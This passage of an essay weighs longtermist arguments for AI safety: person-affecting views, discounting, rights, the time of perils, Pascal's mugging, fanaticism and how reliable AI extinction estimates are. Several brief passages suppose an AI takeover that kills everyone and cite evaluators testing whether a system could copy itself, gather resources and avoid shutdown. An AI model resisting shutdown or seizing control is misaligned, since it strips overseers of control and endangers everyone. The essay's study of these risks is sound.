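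Someone with this view would leave nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives out of the calculation. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that, on this view, the harm of extinction would mainly be the loss of about forty years of life for each of the world's six billion people, unless some people now alive could survive long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy. He put that loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, and said that preventing it would be very important but would not dominate everything else.

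Greaves and MacAskill reply that extinction isn't the only danger from AI. A superintelligent machine, or a dictator who controlled one, might rule a huge population for as long as civilisation lasts. Those people would exist either way, so anyone who cares about making lives good has a reason to prevent them from living badly. This is a good answer for the dictator but a less convincing one for a machine that takes over and kills everyone. The later population would then consist of digital minds, and the person-affecting view gives no reason to care about them unless they are conscious and their lives could have gone better. If the machine leaves nothing conscious behind, the case is the same as extinction and the objection stands.

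Person-affecting views also have a serious problem. A carbon tax changes where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. After a few generations, almost nobody alive would have existed without the tax. If outcomes are worse only when they are worse for somebody, a ruined climate in 2300 is worse for hardly anyone, since its victims would otherwise never have been born. Greaves and MacAskill consider that plainly false, and most people concerned about the climate would agree. Some versions of the view avoid this problem by comparing the people in one future with the people in another, whoever they turn out to be. But those versions also tend to support Greaves and MacAskill's point about a badly ruled future.

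Another way to give future lives less weight is to discount them. At one per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and the argument for strong longtermism fails. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they need a rate of zero, or very close to it. Almost all moral philosophers agree with them about the rate, though in one survey of economists who specialise in discounting, only 38 per cent did. The philosophers seem right. Someone's date of birth is an odd reason to consider their pain less important, and there are better reasons to give the distant future less weight, such as doubt about whether anyone can influence it.

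### Family, country and rights

William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, objects to impartiality itself. His essay for Compact, *Misanthropic Altruism*, begins with a father who values his daughter's smile more than a distant stranger's. He thinks human obligations grow out of particular attachments and that effective altruists treat those attachments as an evolutionary defect. He wants the machines the American government buys to serve the American people, not "some present or future humanity".

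If special duties only make some people count for more, they barely affect the result. Suppose a compatriot alive today counts for a thousand times as much as a stranger in the far future. Greaves and MacAskill's main figure for AI safety then falls from a trillion lives per $100 to a billion. But a father who puts his daughter first isn't counting her as some number of strangers, and Thibeau would presumably say that no number of them could oblige him to abandon her. Greaves and MacAskill themselves accept that a parent may always be permitted to save their own child, and their main examples concern money that people have already decided to give away.

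Thibeau's objection has more force against governments, which spend their citizens' money and owe those citizens something in return. Even so, extinction would kill every American, so a nationalist has an ordinary patriotic reason to prevent it. But he has no reason to value each millionth of a percentage point of reduction in the risk at hundreds of millions of lives.

Even if one option has the best consequences, it does not follow that anyone has to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add a principle about high stakes. They think that people ought to choose something close to the best option when a great deal of good is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. The principle is plausible in wartime, when people accept that they must give up luxuries and sometimes leave their families.

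In *Staking our future*, Andreas Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds to reject such a principle. Other critics question whether tiny benefits to enormous numbers of people can be added up. Suppose a donor can either rescue one trapped miner or reduce each of a trillion future people's chance of dying by one in a billion. The second option saves a thousand lives in expectation, yet the miner has a much stronger claim on the donor than any one of the trillion. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermists should openly attack this way of thinking, since they cannot accommodate it. Greaves and MacAskill attack it by pointing out that a Briton who enlisted in the Second World War made almost no difference to any other individual's chances, yet some such people still had a duty to fight. They also concede that the cases differ in an important way, since a soldier who enlisted was not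 leaving identified people to die whom he could have saved.

Another defence of the principle, *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, calls it "extremely modest". Moderate believers in rights already accept that enough good can override even the most serious constraint, as when someone must break a promise, or even injure a bystander, to save a city. Many people do accept this, but it is an uncomfortable defence of longtermism. If saving a city is enough to override a right, saving 10²⁴ lives always will be, so rights give people very little protection under the moderate view combined with the longtermist's numbers.

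Treating rights as absolute also raises a problem. *The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) observes that everyday actions have large, unforeseeable effects in the long run. Driving to the shops delays other drivers, which changes when they get home and so may change which children they conceive. Over the centuries, the journey will lead to some deaths and prevent others. If causing a death is much worse than failing to prevent one, the deaths outweigh the rescues and the driver should not have made the journey. Mogensen and MacAskill regard this conclusion as absurd, and suggest that the best response is to accept a demanding duty to help others in the long term. A defender of rights could instead say that rights protect people only from harms that somebody could have foreseen, which would avoid the paralysis while still forbidding killing people on the basis of a forecast.

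### Torres's charge

Émile Torres, co-author of the paper on the TESCREAL bundle, criticized this argument in a 2021 Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other raises by a millionth of a percentage point the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. Torres says they would have to flip a coin, since their arithmetic gives both buttons the same value. With Bostrom's larger numbers, Torres writes, "the morally right thing is obviously to sacrifice billions" of living people for a still smaller reduction in risk. Torres warns that political leaders who believed this could cause a genocide.

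The buttons example represents the calculation fairly, but the word "sacrifice" covers both failing to save people and killing them. A health minister who pays for vaccines instead of heart surgery lets some heart patients die, and nobody thinks this entitles her to kill them. Greaves and MacAskill compare choices like the minister's. When they weigh far-future benefits against near-future ones, they count only the far-future benefits that people can obtain without doing net harm in the near future. They also ask whether the long-term good could justify atrocities such as the guillotine, and say they don't think so. They find absolute or nearly absolute prohibitions on such serious violations much more plausible, and add that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good, as France could have had liberal democracy without the Terror.

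Torres acknowledges that some longtermists have proposed such limits, but replies that Bostrom has wanted to keep pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options. This is the better part of the essay, because any protection for individuals has to come from a separate belief in rights, not from the multiplication. A reader of Bostrom's 2003 paper might not share that belief, and Greaves and MacAskill's "almost always" allows exceptions. Still, Torres is predicting what followers might do, and does not cite a longtermist who recommends killing innocent people. Thibeau says that some have already taken the argument "to its violent conclusion". His first example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that nations should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But Yudkowsky was writing about states enforcing an international ban, and he feared for people alive now. Thibeau's second example is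 a cult linked to six killings, but he offers no evidence that its members killed for the sake of future generations.

Torres also quotes the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which says that people can often "simply ignore" the first hundred or even thousand years of an action's effects. The Global Priorities Institute (2021) announced a substantial revision, with a new definition of strong longtermism, in *New Global Priorities Institute working papers*. The change is smaller than the milder wording suggests, because Greaves and MacAskill still allow people to look for the best options by considering the far future first. They do say explicitly in the revised paper that near-future benefits can be large.

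Funding decisions can do harm even though they are different from killing. At $4,000 per life saved, $1 billion moved from bednets to AI safety could have prevented about 250,000 deaths. Longtermist reasoning can also change which living people seem worth helping. Torres quotes a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw grants in the field. Beckstead thought it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He was talking about side effects and accepted that the lives matter about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards, but acting on his reasoning could still leave a family in Malawi without a bednet.

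Restrictions on AI fall between declining to help and doing harm. A donor who gives to AI safety has only not given to a nearby patient, whereas a government that delays a medically useful model stops doctors and patients from using what others are willing to provide. Such a delay may be justified, as delays for drug trials often are, but the longtermists' defence of their charitable priorities does not justify it. The delay needs a separate argument about when a state may burden some people to protect everyone.

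### When high risk makes the future less valuable

The objections so far have been moral. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts longtermists' ethics and their use of expected value, but argues that their calculations are still wrong. Many longtermists believe that existential risk is very high, and Toby Ord puts it at one in six by 2100. Thorstad uses a simple model, which he credits to Ord, to show that higher risk does not make reducing it more valuable, contrary to what readers naturally suppose.

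Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century, and suppose that neither changes. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The first century then contributes *v*(1 − *r*), the second *v*(1 − *r*)², and so on, which adds up to

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks alone. If humanity gets through the century, it has gained *v* and still has a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* ahead of it, which makes *v*/*r* altogether. The chance of getting through has risen by *fr*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, and since the *r* cancels, it is exactly *fv*. With a tenth of the risk removed, the figures are:

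| | *r* = 20% | *r* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of getting through this century (*v*/*r*) | 5*v* | 1,000*v* |
| Chance of getting through, before | 80% | 99.9% |
| Chance of getting through, after | 82% | 99.91% |
| Value of the future, before | 4*v* | 999*v* |
| Value of the future, after | 4.1*v* | 999.1*v* |
| Gain | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent every century, there is far more danger to remove than if it is 0.1 per cent. But there is also probably a much shorter future to protect, because whoever survives this century faces the same risk in the next. The two effects cancel exactly, so in either case even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only *v*, the value of one more century of human life.

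This undermines Bostrom's calculation. His 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries, but at a constant risk of 20 per cent per century it can expect to survive for four. Removing a fixed amount of risk, as he does, is worth that amount multiplied by *v*/*r*. With his billion people per century and a 20 per cent risk, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹, or 50 lives, rather than his hundred million. The risk per century would have to be as low as one in ten million to produce his figure.

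But a century of human life is worth a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. With ten billion lives per century and a total risk of 20 per cent, the work would be worth about 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100, which is still twice as good as bednets. The inputs are too uncertain for a factor of two to show which is better. The estimate does make AI safety reasonable to fund, but it falls far short of showing that malaria is a distraction.

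Longtermists can complicate the model by allowing for future centuries to be better or more populous than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v*. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5*v*. Longtermists can also suppose that people today might found institutions that reduce the risk in every future century. Permanently cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth five-ninths of *v*, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45*v*. These gains are larger, but none is astronomical unless the initial risk is low.

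### The time of perils

Longtermists who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must also assume that the risk will later fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk will remain high for several centuries and then fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Thorstad traces the phrase to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations suddenly acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that some learn to set limits on it while others perish.

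The hypothesis greatly changes the results if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is close to zero. The table shows the results of Thorstad's version of the model for a current risk of 20 per cent per century, reduced by a tenth in this century only.

| Length of the dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| It never ends | 20% | 0.1*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1% | 1.6*v* |
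| 2 centuries | one in a million | 16,000*v* |
| 20 centuries | one in a million | 290*v* |
| 50 centuries | one in a million | 0.5*v* |

The case for the hypothesis is partly historical. Humanity survived for more than 200,000 years without the ability to destroy itself, so people probably created most of today's danger and can perhaps remove it. Richer societies also usually spend more on safety, and settlers on other planets would survive a disaster that destroyed the Earth. Many longtermists put most of their hope in AI. Torres quotes Jaan Tallinn's view that if people get AI right, all the other risks become "much more manageable", and Bostrom has written that a friendly superintelligence would reduce or eliminate many of them.

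Thorstad judges the hypothesis poorly supported, and there are good reasons to doubt each of these hopes. The historical record suggests that natural risks are small, but it is no guide to whether people will stop creating new risks. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI have all become concerns within a single century, and nobody has explained why no others should follow. Distance protects settlers from asteroids and most diseases, but much less from a hostile machine, since digital minds would find space travel easier than people do. A risk of one in a million per century amounts to an average of one extinction every hundred million years, which would be remarkable for any civilisation, especially one that keeps gaining new powers.

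A superintelligent guardian could in principle keep the risk that low, and is the most plausible way to do so. But it would have to stay benevolent and in control for thousands of centuries, detecting and stopping every dangerous experiment. Greaves and MacAskill describe an immortal machine that monitors every aspect of society as one of the catastrophes to avoid, and that machine differs from the guardian only in its goals.

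However, longtermists do not have to be confident that the perils will end. If someone gives a one per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million, and otherwise expects the danger to continue for ever, the expected gain is still about 160*v*, 1,600 times what the constant-risk model gives. A sceptic could bring the gain down to an ordinary size only by being almost certain that lasting safety is impossible, and the evidence does not support that much certainty. But more than 99.9 per cent of the 160*v* comes from a possibility that the person making the calculation considers 99 per cent likely to be false.

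## Very small probabilities of very large losses

A one per cent chance of lasting safety is enough for a longtermist's calculation to favour acting, and most people are prepared to act on one per cent. But the same calculation favours acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance if the imagined loss is large enough. Critics object that anyone who reasons this way can never dismiss a sufficiently frightening story. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Beckstead, whose ideas these critics attack, all helped to develop the objection, and every answer to it has unwelcome consequences.

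### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly loss. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) raises the same problem with finite stakes. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one fewer arrow, is a tower of powers of three with about 7.6 trillion levels.

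Yudkowsky's difficulty was that even if bigger threats deserve less belief, their probability may not fall as fast as their size grows. In one standard way of formalising Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes half as probable with each extra binary digit needed to describe it. Adding another arrow to the number in the threat takes only a few more digits, so it makes the threat somewhat less probable and incomparably larger. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that would take a great deal of computing to simulate, but noticed that this would favour the hypothesis that galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. He had no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. His main worry was that an AI built to follow such calculations strictly would hand over the money.

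Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, uses smaller numbers. His mugger has forgotten his gun and has to bargain. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days,

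and Pascal hands over the wallet. More doubt wouldn't have saved him. If he had said one in *N*, the mugger could have promised 100*N* days and left him with the same surplus.

Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to name a single probability for every possible promise. He is more careful earlier in the conversation, when he allows a one in 1,000 chance that the man would bring back 100 livres but thinks 20,000 livres much less likely. If his doubt always grew at least in proportion to the promise, no promise would tempt him. That rule is sensible for dealing with strangers who want money, but it is much worse as a general rule about evidence, because anyone who followed it would have trouble believing astronomers about the number of stars.

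The principle that leads Pascal to hand over his wallet is called fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V*, with nothing otherwise, is better than *v* for certain. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, because *V* only has to exceed *v*/ε. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving slightly more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives would then be better than saving one life for certain. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) also includes losses in the principle, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Critics of AI safety have this claim about losses in mind.

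### Fifty thousand trades

Fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. The man accepts, and the devil keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the remaining chance by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the man has almost no chance of getting any extra life.

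| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The man dies that night, though every trade seemed good when he made it. If each ticket is better than the one before, the last should be better than the first. Someone offered these trades can accept that conclusion, refuse one of the trades, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

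Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who accepts the conclusion reckless, which is nearly the same as being a fanatic. Consider a game that gives 2 happy years with a probability of a half, 4 with a quarter, 8 with an eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the expected number of years, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected happy years would therefore rather play than receive any prize the game can give. If they played and won 1,024 years, they would give them up for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar game for reckless people who don't use expected value at all. Reckless people will also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Even if their descendants became almost certain that infinite goods were impossible, they would probably still spend nearly everything looking for one when they could build a utopia instead.

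If the man refuses one of the trades, he is timid. At some point he must hold that no prize, however large, could make up for losing a thousandth of his chance. Beckstead and Thomas show that this view, which may sound like ordinary prudence, has odd consequences. Suppose a raffle offers a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person says that no number of lives saved at 9.9 per cent would be better. Now improve the raffle so that 99 in every 100 winning tickets save 10,000 lives and the other saves 999. That is surely better. Repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger prize by ten and taking one life from the smaller. After a thousand steps, the smaller prize is zero and the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number of lives, which the timid person has already said is no better than the original. So they must reject one of the steps, even though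 it loses only one life in a case that is 99 times less likely than the one in which it saves ten times as many.

The simplest reason for being timid is that value has an upper limit. If so, the value of helping people now depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would matter very little if enough had gone well in distant galaxies long ago.

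Timidity about losses is even harder to defend. It requires a limit to how bad things can be, and near that limit a timid person would choose a slightly smaller chance of vastly more suffering over a slightly larger chance of much less. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. Critics who cap the badness of catastrophes to keep the sums manageable have to accept this preference, but those who think extinction is bad only for the people alive at the time need no cap, because the loss is already limited to about eight billion people.

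The last response to the paradox is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is worse than the first. If the devil laid out all the tickets and let the man choose, the man could not defend any choice. Every ticket except the last would be worse than the next one, and the last would be worse than the first. He might even pay to get his first ticket back, and then begin trading again. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this answer, though they concede that their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

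### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion and thinks the alternatives are worse. He first argues that people should not trust their intuition against it, because they handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as with a one in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are good reasons to distrust people who dismiss a 1 per cent risk, but they are weaker evidence about odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, where no experience could show whether the intuition is mistaken.

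Wilkinson's stronger argument concerns consistency. Suppose someone prefers a 90 per cent chance of saving two lives to saving one for certain. It seems they should also prefer a 90 per cent chance of saving two million lives to saving one million for certain. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must either give up this kind of consistency or let their choices depend on absurdly small differences in probability. He adds that their rankings of options will depend on events they cannot affect, even those in ancient Egypt, so a donor might have to study ancient history before choosing a charity.

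The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value works well on average if people repeat their bets often enough, but a person lives only once and will die long before an extreme long shot succeeds. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that many people are making such choices, so the gains and losses should average out. This reply works for moderately long odds but fails for the devil's last ticket. If everyone on Earth held one, the chance that at least one would work would be less than one in a hundred billion. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would let the gains and losses average out, but that is a lot for a donor to assume.

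### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, an idea the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a letter of 1714. This gives people a reason to refuse the mugger, but it is hard to choose the threshold. If people ignore any probability below one in 100,000, they will refuse offers just below that threshold. But if value has no limit, they will still sacrifice any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough one, which is hardly more reasonable than accepting the offers they refuse.

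The rule also depends on how finely people describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten more happy years includes countless slightly different ways those years could go, each very improbable, and someone who ignored them all would be indifferent to the offer. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. But under their version, the value of a gamble still changes abruptly at the threshold. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. A vague threshold might make the change less abrupt, but someone would still have to say roughly where it lies.

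Even a workable threshold for ignoring small probabilities might not give critics grounds to reject longtermism. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that people can discount small probabilities, and so escape Pascal's mugger, without abandoning longtermism. Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* suggests that reason may neither require nor forbid fanatical choices. On that view, a donor may refuse the mugger and fund bednets, but can't call another donor irrational for paying him.

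How much longtermism needs these tiny probabilities depends on the facts. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) compares spending $1 million on public health, which would save about 333 lives, with spending it on preventing existential catastrophe. On a cautious estimate, the second option lowers the risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two chances in a hundred trillion. Thornley reports that this option comes out more than a hundred billion times better under two further assumptions about a future in which humanity settles space. The first is a chance of at least one in a thousand that later events would very rarely undo the benefit, and the second is a chance of at least one in a million that the average star could support 10²⁵ lives at a time. If those chances are independent, the probability that the spending prevents a catastrophe and both of these conditions hold is about 2 × 10⁻²³,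 which is lower than the chance that the devil's last ticket works.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism may depend either on plausible but uncertain claims about the world or on a tolerance for this kind of bet. This serious concession makes "a hundred billion times better" a poor guide to how anyone should spend a million dollars.

### The total risk and the effect of one grant

Advocates of AI safety usually put the total risk of catastrophe at one per cent or more. If they are right, trying to prevent it is very different from paying the mugger. Nobody would call a passenger fanatical for getting off a plane with a one per cent chance of crashing. As early as 2015, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on a rationalist forum, complained that people had begun to apply the term "Pascal's mugging" to any argument that combined low probabilities with huge stakes.

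The odds do become tiny for a single grant. Tarsney mentions, for comparison, a case in which $100 billion of safety work would reduce the risk from 4 per cent to 3 per cent. A donor who funded all of it would have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. There would be a 96 per cent chance that no catastrophe was coming and a 3 per cent chance that one would happen anyway. If the work were split into 100,000 equal grants, each $1 million grant would have a one in ten million chance of making the difference.

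Voting and seat belts are similar. The odds for them in this table are invented to match the grant's.

| One act | Chance that it makes the difference | If everybody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing a seat belt on one drive | 1 in 10 million | 20 lives saved a day, with 200 million drives |
| Casting one vote | 1 in 10 million | The voters decide the election |
| Making one $1 million grant | 1 in 10 million | The risk falls from 4% to 3% |
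| Paying Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Still 1 in 10 quadrillion |

A driver who makes two trips a day for fifty years has about a one in 270 chance that a seat belt will save their life at some point. A voter with a one in ten million chance of deciding an election does $500 of good in expectation if their candidate would make fifty million people $100 better off each. Wearing a belt on one trip or casting one vote will almost certainly change nothing, but neither act is fanatical. The mugger's case is different because the doubt is about whether he has magic powers at all, and that would be no likelier if eight billion people gave him their wallets.

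Anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities therefore faces an awkward choice. Applying a threshold of one in a million to each act would rule out the grant, but it would also let drivers go without seat belts on every trip. Applying it to all the acts together would support wearing seat belts, but the AI safety programme would also pass the threshold.

However, the comparison makes the grant look better than it is. Crashes are frequent enough for statisticians to count the lives that seat belts save, whereas the grant's one in ten million chance comes from dividing a guess about the whole programme by 100,000. The grants also tend to succeed or fail together. One driver's jammed belt doesn't stop other belts from working, but all 100,000 grants are wasted if nobody can make a superhuman machine safe by the methods on offer. Later donors may also do less good than the average. If the first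 $10 billion achieved nine-tenths of the reduction, each later $1 million would have only about a one in 90 million chance of making a difference.

The mugging objection applies to some longtermist arguments. When Bostrom values reducing extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point at a hundred million lives, that value comes entirely from the enormous stake, and he does not need the total risk to be high. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* takes this reasoning to its conclusion. Its mugger asks for a pint in a pub, citing realistic facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. Anyone who would fund a laboratory solely because 10⁻³⁰ of a vast future is still vast has no obvious reason to refuse to buy the pint.

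A law that slowed every AI developer would resemble the whole $100 billion programme more than one grant. Critics therefore can't fairly accuse its supporters of gambling on a one-in-ten-million chance, but the supporters can't use a small donor's excuse either, because the law's costs would also fall on everybody. Both sides need a believable figure for the total. The division gives one in ten million even if someone made up the 4 per cent and the 3 per cent, and Tarsney's cautious estimate for the same $1 million is five million times smaller.

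## What the probability estimates for AI catastrophe rest on

Tarsney's 4 per cent was only an illustration, but anyone who wants to justify a large safety programme, or a law that slows AI down, needs a real figure of that kind. Critics call all such figures speculative. Some mean that the catastrophe has never happened, which is true but would be true of any human extinction before it occurred. Others make the much more serious complaint that nobody has good grounds for expecting the catastrophe.

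El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, separates "observable" risks, such as lost jobs, bias and concentrated power, from "speculative" ones, such as misaligned superintelligence and machines that keep improving themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement in 1965, and El Louadi argues that sixty years without an instance of it should make people more sceptical. But its absence is evidence only if it would probably have happened by now. For most of those sixty years computers could barely hold a conversation, so believers and sceptics alike expected nothing to happen. El Louadi's first example of an observable risk, "300M+ jobs at risk", is also a forecast, since people still have those jobs.

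### The case against putting a number on it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the serious complaint carefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They considered whether past cases, a theory or the judgement of forecasters could support a usable probability of extinction by AI, and concluded that none of them could. (What a government should do without a usable number is a separate question.)

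An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing by counting crashes among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to count. Defenders reply that people often have to reason from loose comparisons, and that several are available here. The trouble is that they disagree. *Homo sapiens* outlasted every other human species, which is a bad omen for whoever is about to become the second most intelligent thing on the planet. On the other hand, people have predicted the end of the world many times and it is still here. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) recalls a forecast that has just expired. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their formula was

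population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99,

which fitted the historical record well. For 2010 it gives about 11 billion people. There were about 7 billion, because birth rates had fallen. A list of failed doomsdays proves less than it seems to, since nobody would be alive to add a correct one. But von Foerster's mistake is a fair warning to anyone who extends a steep curve in AI progress without asking what drives it.

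A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that nuclear reactions in the air could release with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the fire would go out. Nobody has similar equations for whether a trained AI system will act against people. Defenders of the estimates argue that powerful agents would tend to seek more power, but philosophers dispute this.

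The estimates rest on judgement. Forecasters who do well on elections and wars have earned some trust, but they earned it on questions that come up often, unlike extinction. If one forecaster puts a risk at 3 per cent and another at 0.4 per cent, finding out who is right would require observing about a hundred comparable risks. Even then, if 3 per cent were correct, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no disasters.

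People who are sure the danger is tiny also lack a reference class or theory to support their estimates. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, for example, Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer and AI entrepreneur, ranks extinction by AI "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow".

### What forecasters and researchers expect

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that organisers can test forecasters on easier questions about AI, then trust the accurate ones on the hard question. The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to trying this. It ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, with 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on short-term questions, and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI. Participants forecast alone and then argued in teams, with prizes for explanations that persuaded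 others. These were their median forecasts:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

In a follow-up study, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks discussing each other's reasons, but neither group changed its estimates much. The worried group finished with a median of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 per cent. The groups identified evidence that would matter to both, such as testers like METR finding by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the researchers estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The groups were much closer on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand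 years, with medians of 40 and 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly the world would change.

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, which is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate of extinction risk. However, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they expected, so identifying the accurate forecasters does not show which extinction estimate to believe.

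Surveys collect estimates from more people, but in less depth. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences since 2016. Its 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave a median chance of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some respondents were asked a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so at least one of these medians is wrong. Respondents also gave an even chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the date when machines could take over every occupation at 2116. These inconsistencies suggest that respondents, though they know a great deal about neural networks, do not have settled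 views about the distant future.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in 2024 and published it in September 2026. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of the 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. This may not be a sharp increase on the 5 per cent median, because the share who gave at least 10 per cent was already between 38 and 51 per cent in 2023, depending on the wording. Alexander uses the survey to rebut the charge that AI companies invented the danger to promote themselves. It is good evidence against that charge, since most respondents were academics with no company to promote, but much weaker evidence that 10 per cent is the right number.

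Individual experts' estimates are no easier to check. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology know best. The complaint is fair because, although Hubinger knows how Anthropic trains its models, neither he nor anyone else has a record of predicting extinctions.

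### Multiplying the steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, tried in 2021 to make the judgement easier to inspect by splitting it into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The last column of the table shows what his result would be if one step were certain and the others were unchanged.

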